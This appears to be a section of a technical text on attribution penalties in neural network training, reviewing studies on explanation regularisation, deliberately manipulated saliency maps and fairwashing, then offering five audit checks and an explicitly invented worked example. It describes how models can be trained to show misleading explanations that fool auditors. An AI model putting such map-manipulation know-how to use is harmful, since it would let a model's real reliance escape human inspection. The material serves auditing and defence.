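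In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a planted shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually indicates the label, and tested them on images without that correlation. Raising the learning rate increased accuracy and moved attributions from the shortcut to the real feature, until training became unstable. On CIFAR images without a planted shortcut, larger learning rates also reduced the share of attribution on the background.

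The proposed mechanism is that a large learning rate makes the network confident early, while it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right for 975 of 1,000 examples. The 25 exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss when the network's output favours the shortcut's answer by 1, but 95% when it favours that answer by 5. The next updates then mostly push the network away from the shortcut. This can't help if the shortcut is right for every training example, such as when every cow in the training set stands on grass.

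Barsbey and colleagues measured where the attributions fell, not how much they varied between inputs. A large learning rate can also reduce stability across model updates, since Meyer and colleagues found that higher rates made gradients change more after retraining. A team that cares about both could try a large rate for the first model and a small one for later fine-tuning, but would have to test this combination on its own data.

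## Checking that the model changed and not only its explanations

Training lowers a penalty in whatever way is easiest, which can mean changing the saliency map without changing the features behind the predictions. Take the earlier classifier whose score for "cow" is 0.2·(animal) + 0.8·(grass). Suppose its last layer takes the 0.2 from the cow's position and the 0.8 from the background, so a map of that layer puts 80% of the attribution on the background. A penalty on this map might train an earlier layer to copy the grass signal to the cow's position. The last layer then gets the whole score from there, so the map lies entirely on the cow even though every picture's score is the same as before.

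(The background-only linear model in the discussion of DRE had a consistency loss of 0 without any such change.)

### Text classifiers trained on marked words

The most thorough test of this danger comes from text classifiers trained with a kind of attribution penalty called explanation regularisation. The penalty guides the classifier using words that people have marked, such as the words of praise in a positive review.

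Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) built *ER-TEST*, an early benchmark for this check. They trained the language model BigBird on sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), among other tasks. They then tested it on datasets from other sources, contrast sets (real texts that people have edited so that the right answer changes), and sentences built from templates to test one ability, such as handling negation.

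The penalty had little effect in-distribution but often helped elsewhere. One version that used input × gradient as the attribution had 94.1% accuracy on SST, compared with 94.2% without the penalty. On a set of long film reviews called Movies, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. On a contrast set of film reviews, the model got both the original and its edited versions right in 81% of cases, up from 74%. Some versions made results worse, and one lowered accuracy on Movies to 74.7%.

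A natural explanation is that the models had learned to rely on the marked words, but these tests measured only predictions. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested the explanation itself. They trained a BigBird model on SST with 15 seeds per setting, and based the penalty on one of three attribution methods:

- top-layer attention, which covers only the last layer
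- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers
- input × gradient, which depends on the whole network

They then examined each model with all three methods and with two not used in training, ALTI and DecompX. Both trace each word's contribution through the layers, and both did well when the researchers checked fidelity by removing words.

The plausibility score (AUC) is the probability, in per cent, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions would score about 50. "Joint" training adds the penalty to the classification loss. "Constrained" training minimises the classification loss while keeping the penalty close to its lowest achievable value. The last column gives the average F1 score on four other sets of reviews (Movies, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon).

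| Training | AUC, method used in training | AUC, DecompX | F1 on SST | Mean F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
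| Constrained, input × gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

With joint training on attention, the attention map came to resemble the human marks, but the DecompX score hardly moved and the ALTI score rose only a little, from 59.0 to 64.5. Almost all of the change in attention was in the last layer, so the lower layers could still mix in information from unmarked words, as in the cow example.

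Joint training on rollout barely changed any attribution, yet F1 on the other reviews rose by 0.8 points, almost as much as with attention, so greater reliance on the marked words can't explain the gain. Only the constrained versions of rollout and input × gradient clearly changed the DecompX attributions, and both did worse than ordinary training on every dataset. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the link between the penalty and reliance on the marked words, and that this reliance does not seem to cause the OOD gains.

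They suggest that the penalty may instead reduce the number of training runs that generalise badly. On Movies, joint training on attention reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The average gain was 2.1 points, only about 1.6 standard errors. The gains in ER-TEST may have been larger because Joshi and colleagues used only three seeds. They found a 5.7-point gain on Movies with input × gradient, whereas the gain over 15 seeds was 0.1 points.

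This evidence covers one language model and one task. The constrained versions are extreme, so a moderate increase in reliance might still help. The marks on SST also come from a heuristic applied to phrase ratings, and a model forced to follow them closely may lose context it needs.

The most useful finding for practitioners may be that plausibility did not predict OOD performance, whether the researchers measured plausibility on familiar or new reviews. How closely the maps match human marks is therefore a poor basis for choosing λ.

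Later results are also mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models on 14 versions of several text tasks, with a penalty on last-layer attention. The penalty raised average performance in six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones, but the other three models did not show this pattern. The penalty also did not reliably make predictions more consistent between seeds.

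### Networks trained to show a chosen map

Nobody intended the maps in these experiments to mislead, but earlier research showed that someone could make maps misleading on purpose. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks so that their saliency maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

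They then checked one of the networks by removing pixels. When they removed the pixels that the original map ranked highest, the performance of the original and manipulated networks fell by almost the same amount. Removing the pixels that the new map ranked highest reduced performance less than removing random pixels did. The manipulated network was still using much the same regions as the original, and its new map was a worse guide to them than a random choice of pixels.

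Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why this is possible. They proved that any classifier can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has almost any chosen gradient map. The proof assumes that realistic data vary in far fewer directions than the input has features. For example, most changes to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph produce noise, not another photograph. Training determines how the output changes between realistic photographs, but does not constrain how it changes in other directions. The gradient has a component in every direction, so most of it is unconstrained.

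The earlier toy model with two identical features, x₁ and x₂, has one such free direction. Its gradient can be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (−8, 10) without any change in the predictions, although the last makes x₁ appear to count against the class. An attribution penalty can move a model along this free direction without reducing accuracy, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. In the toy model, this turns all three gradients into (1, 1). Attribution maps made this way were considerably harder to manipulate, but estimating which directions lie along the data took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10.

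Projection also discards information that matters under distribution shift, because a shift can move the data in the directions that projection removes. For example, the models (2, 0) and (0, 2) have identical projected explanations but make different predictions if x₁ and x₂ stop matching.

Most later work on detection takes the position of an outside auditor concerned about fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines how faithful a misleading surrogate can be to the unfair model it explains. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses anomaly detection to find models that behave differently on the artificial inputs that methods such as LIME create.

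*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that several detection strategies exist but cannot completely eliminate fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that detection is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely. That result concerns the worst case. A team checking its own model has an easier task because it has the weights, the training data and a version of the model without the penalty.

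### Five checks

A team should run these checks on the model trained with the penalty and on one trained the same way without it. The table assumes the penalty was meant to stop a classifier from using the background.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the model with a method not used in training | This map also moves off the background | Only the map used in training moves |
| 2. Remove or swap the background | The output changes no more than after a harmless edit | The output changes about as much as it did without the penalty |
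| 3. Plant a known shortcut and repeat the training | Without the shortcut, accuracy matches that of a model that never saw it | Accuracy is as low as after ordinary training with the shortcut |
| 4. Randomise the weights | The map changes completely | The map looks much the same |
| 5. Test on a shift absent from training | Accuracy beats the model without the penalty by more than the variation between seeds | There is no gain, or seed noise could explain it |

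For the first check, the new attribution method should depend on parts of the network other than those the penalty targets, as DecompX does when the penalty applies to last-layer attention. Because attribution methods disagree even about ordinary models, each method's results should be compared between models trained with and without the penalty. The fidelity of the new maps is also worth measuring. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, used Integrated Gradients in training and then tested other methods, including DeepLift. For a classifier trained on SST and tested on IMDB reviews, comprehensiveness measured with DeepLift was 0.61, compared with 0.27 for ordinary training.

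Passing the first check doesn't prove that the model changed, because two methods can be wrong in the same way. When Heo and colleagues manipulated the maps of one method, the maps of other methods often changed too.

The second check is the most direct because it depends on the model's output, not on an attribution map. For photographs, it is the earlier pasting test, with the animal placed on a background typical of the other class. Pasting leaves visible edges, so a control should paste the animal onto another background typical of its own class. The edits must also be realistic. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a barely visible change can flip a prediction without revealing which concepts the model uses.

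*UNMASK* (2026) describes a low-effort screening test for text that doesn't require editing the inputs. A version for photographs would use pictures of animals other than cows and compare how often the model predicts "cow" with and without grass. A higher rate with grass suggests a shortcut, although the two groups of pictures may differ in other ways.

A removal test can miss a feature that has a substitute. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that, in language models, such a test measures whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model uses it internally. If grass and a fence are each enough for the model to predict "cow", removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so the team should test removing both together. The team should also replace the animal and confirm that the prediction changes, because a model that ignores the whole picture would pass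 a test that swaps only backgrounds.

The third check is to plant a shortcut in the data, so that it is known what the model should ignore. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) added small squares to pictures of clothing. The squares indicated the class in training but not in testing. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy on the test images, compared with 89.1% for a network that never saw the squares. The gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* restored accuracy to 89.4%. HINT, which rewards attribution in the right place, left it at 58.2%, although the Grad-CAM score for the square fell from 35% to 28%.

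The same experiment shows that the first check can raise a false alarm. With the gradient penalty, the input-gradient score for the square fell to 0, but the Grad-CAM score fell only from 35% to 24%. Based on the Grad-CAM score, the network still used the square, even though its accuracy had fully recovered.

Training with deliberately wrong masks is a useful control. On handwritten digits, a method called CDEP raised accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones, so hardly any of the gain depended on the masks being correct.

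A method that works on a planted square may still fail on a natural shortcut, because the square sits in a corner, while grass surrounds the cow and may partly cover it. The model may also rely on shortcuts that nobody has marked. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised attribution on coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, the new maps highlighted the dark corners of the images. If a model fails the check, finding the training images responsible can help. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this for a network that mistook a sheep for a cow because of a planted red patch, and found that the most influential training images contained the patch.

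The fourth check tests the attribution method rather than the model. It comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized a model's weights to see whether the attribution maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed this test. One version randomizes the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. The comparison between the original and new maps should use a numerical measure, such as rank correlation, because a map can look convincing just by tracing the edges of objects. An explainer that always gives the same attributions fails this check, but a method that passes can still be misleading. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a bare minimum, and Grad-CAM passed it in 2018, a year before Heo and colleagues manipulated its maps.

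The last check is closest to what most users want, provided the team hasn't used the shifted data to choose settings. But it covers only one shift and can't show why accuracy rose. The classifiers trained on rollout became more accurate without relying more on the marked words, and in DRE's ablation, the version with the lowest consistency loss was not the most accurate.

### A worked case with invented numbers

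In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a classifier that tells cows from camels, penalizing Grad-CAM attribution outside the animal. The team then tests the classifier on 1,000 new photographs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Average share of Grad-CAM attribution on the background | 40% | 5% |
| Predictions that flip with the other animal's background | 34% | 30% |
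| Predictions that flip with another background of the same kind | 3% | 3% |

The penalty removed seven-eighths of the background attribution but only about an eighth of the flips. In the control, pasting alone accounted for about 3 of the remaining 30 points.

Under a simple model, a small background share can flip only a limited number of predictions, even if many decisions are close. Suppose the score is the sum of an animal part and a background part, and the swap reverses the sign of the background part. The prediction then flips only if the background contributed more than half of the score. If the background share averages 5%, it can reach one half in at most 10% of the photographs, because any more would push the average above 5%. The new map therefore allows for flips in about 10% of cases, or 13% with the effect of pasting, but the team observed 30%. The old map, with an average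 share of 40%, allowed for up to 80%, so the classifier's behaviour is compatible with the old map but not with the new one, unless the pasted backgrounds are much stronger signals than the originals.

Swapping the backgrounds also lowers accuracy, from 95% to 67% if 290 of the 300 flips turn a right answer into a wrong one and the other 10 do the reverse.

The fine-tuned classifier is slightly better than the original, but its explanations are worse. An auditor would have seen the problem in the old maps but would probably approve the model after seeing the new ones. Increasing λ might only make the maps look cleaner. A better remedy is to add photographs with swapped backgrounds to the training set, labelled by the animal, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The team should then repeat the test with backgrounds not used in training. If only 4% of predictions flip but Grad-CAM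 still puts 20% of its attribution on the background, the team should trust the flip rate and look for a better attribution method.
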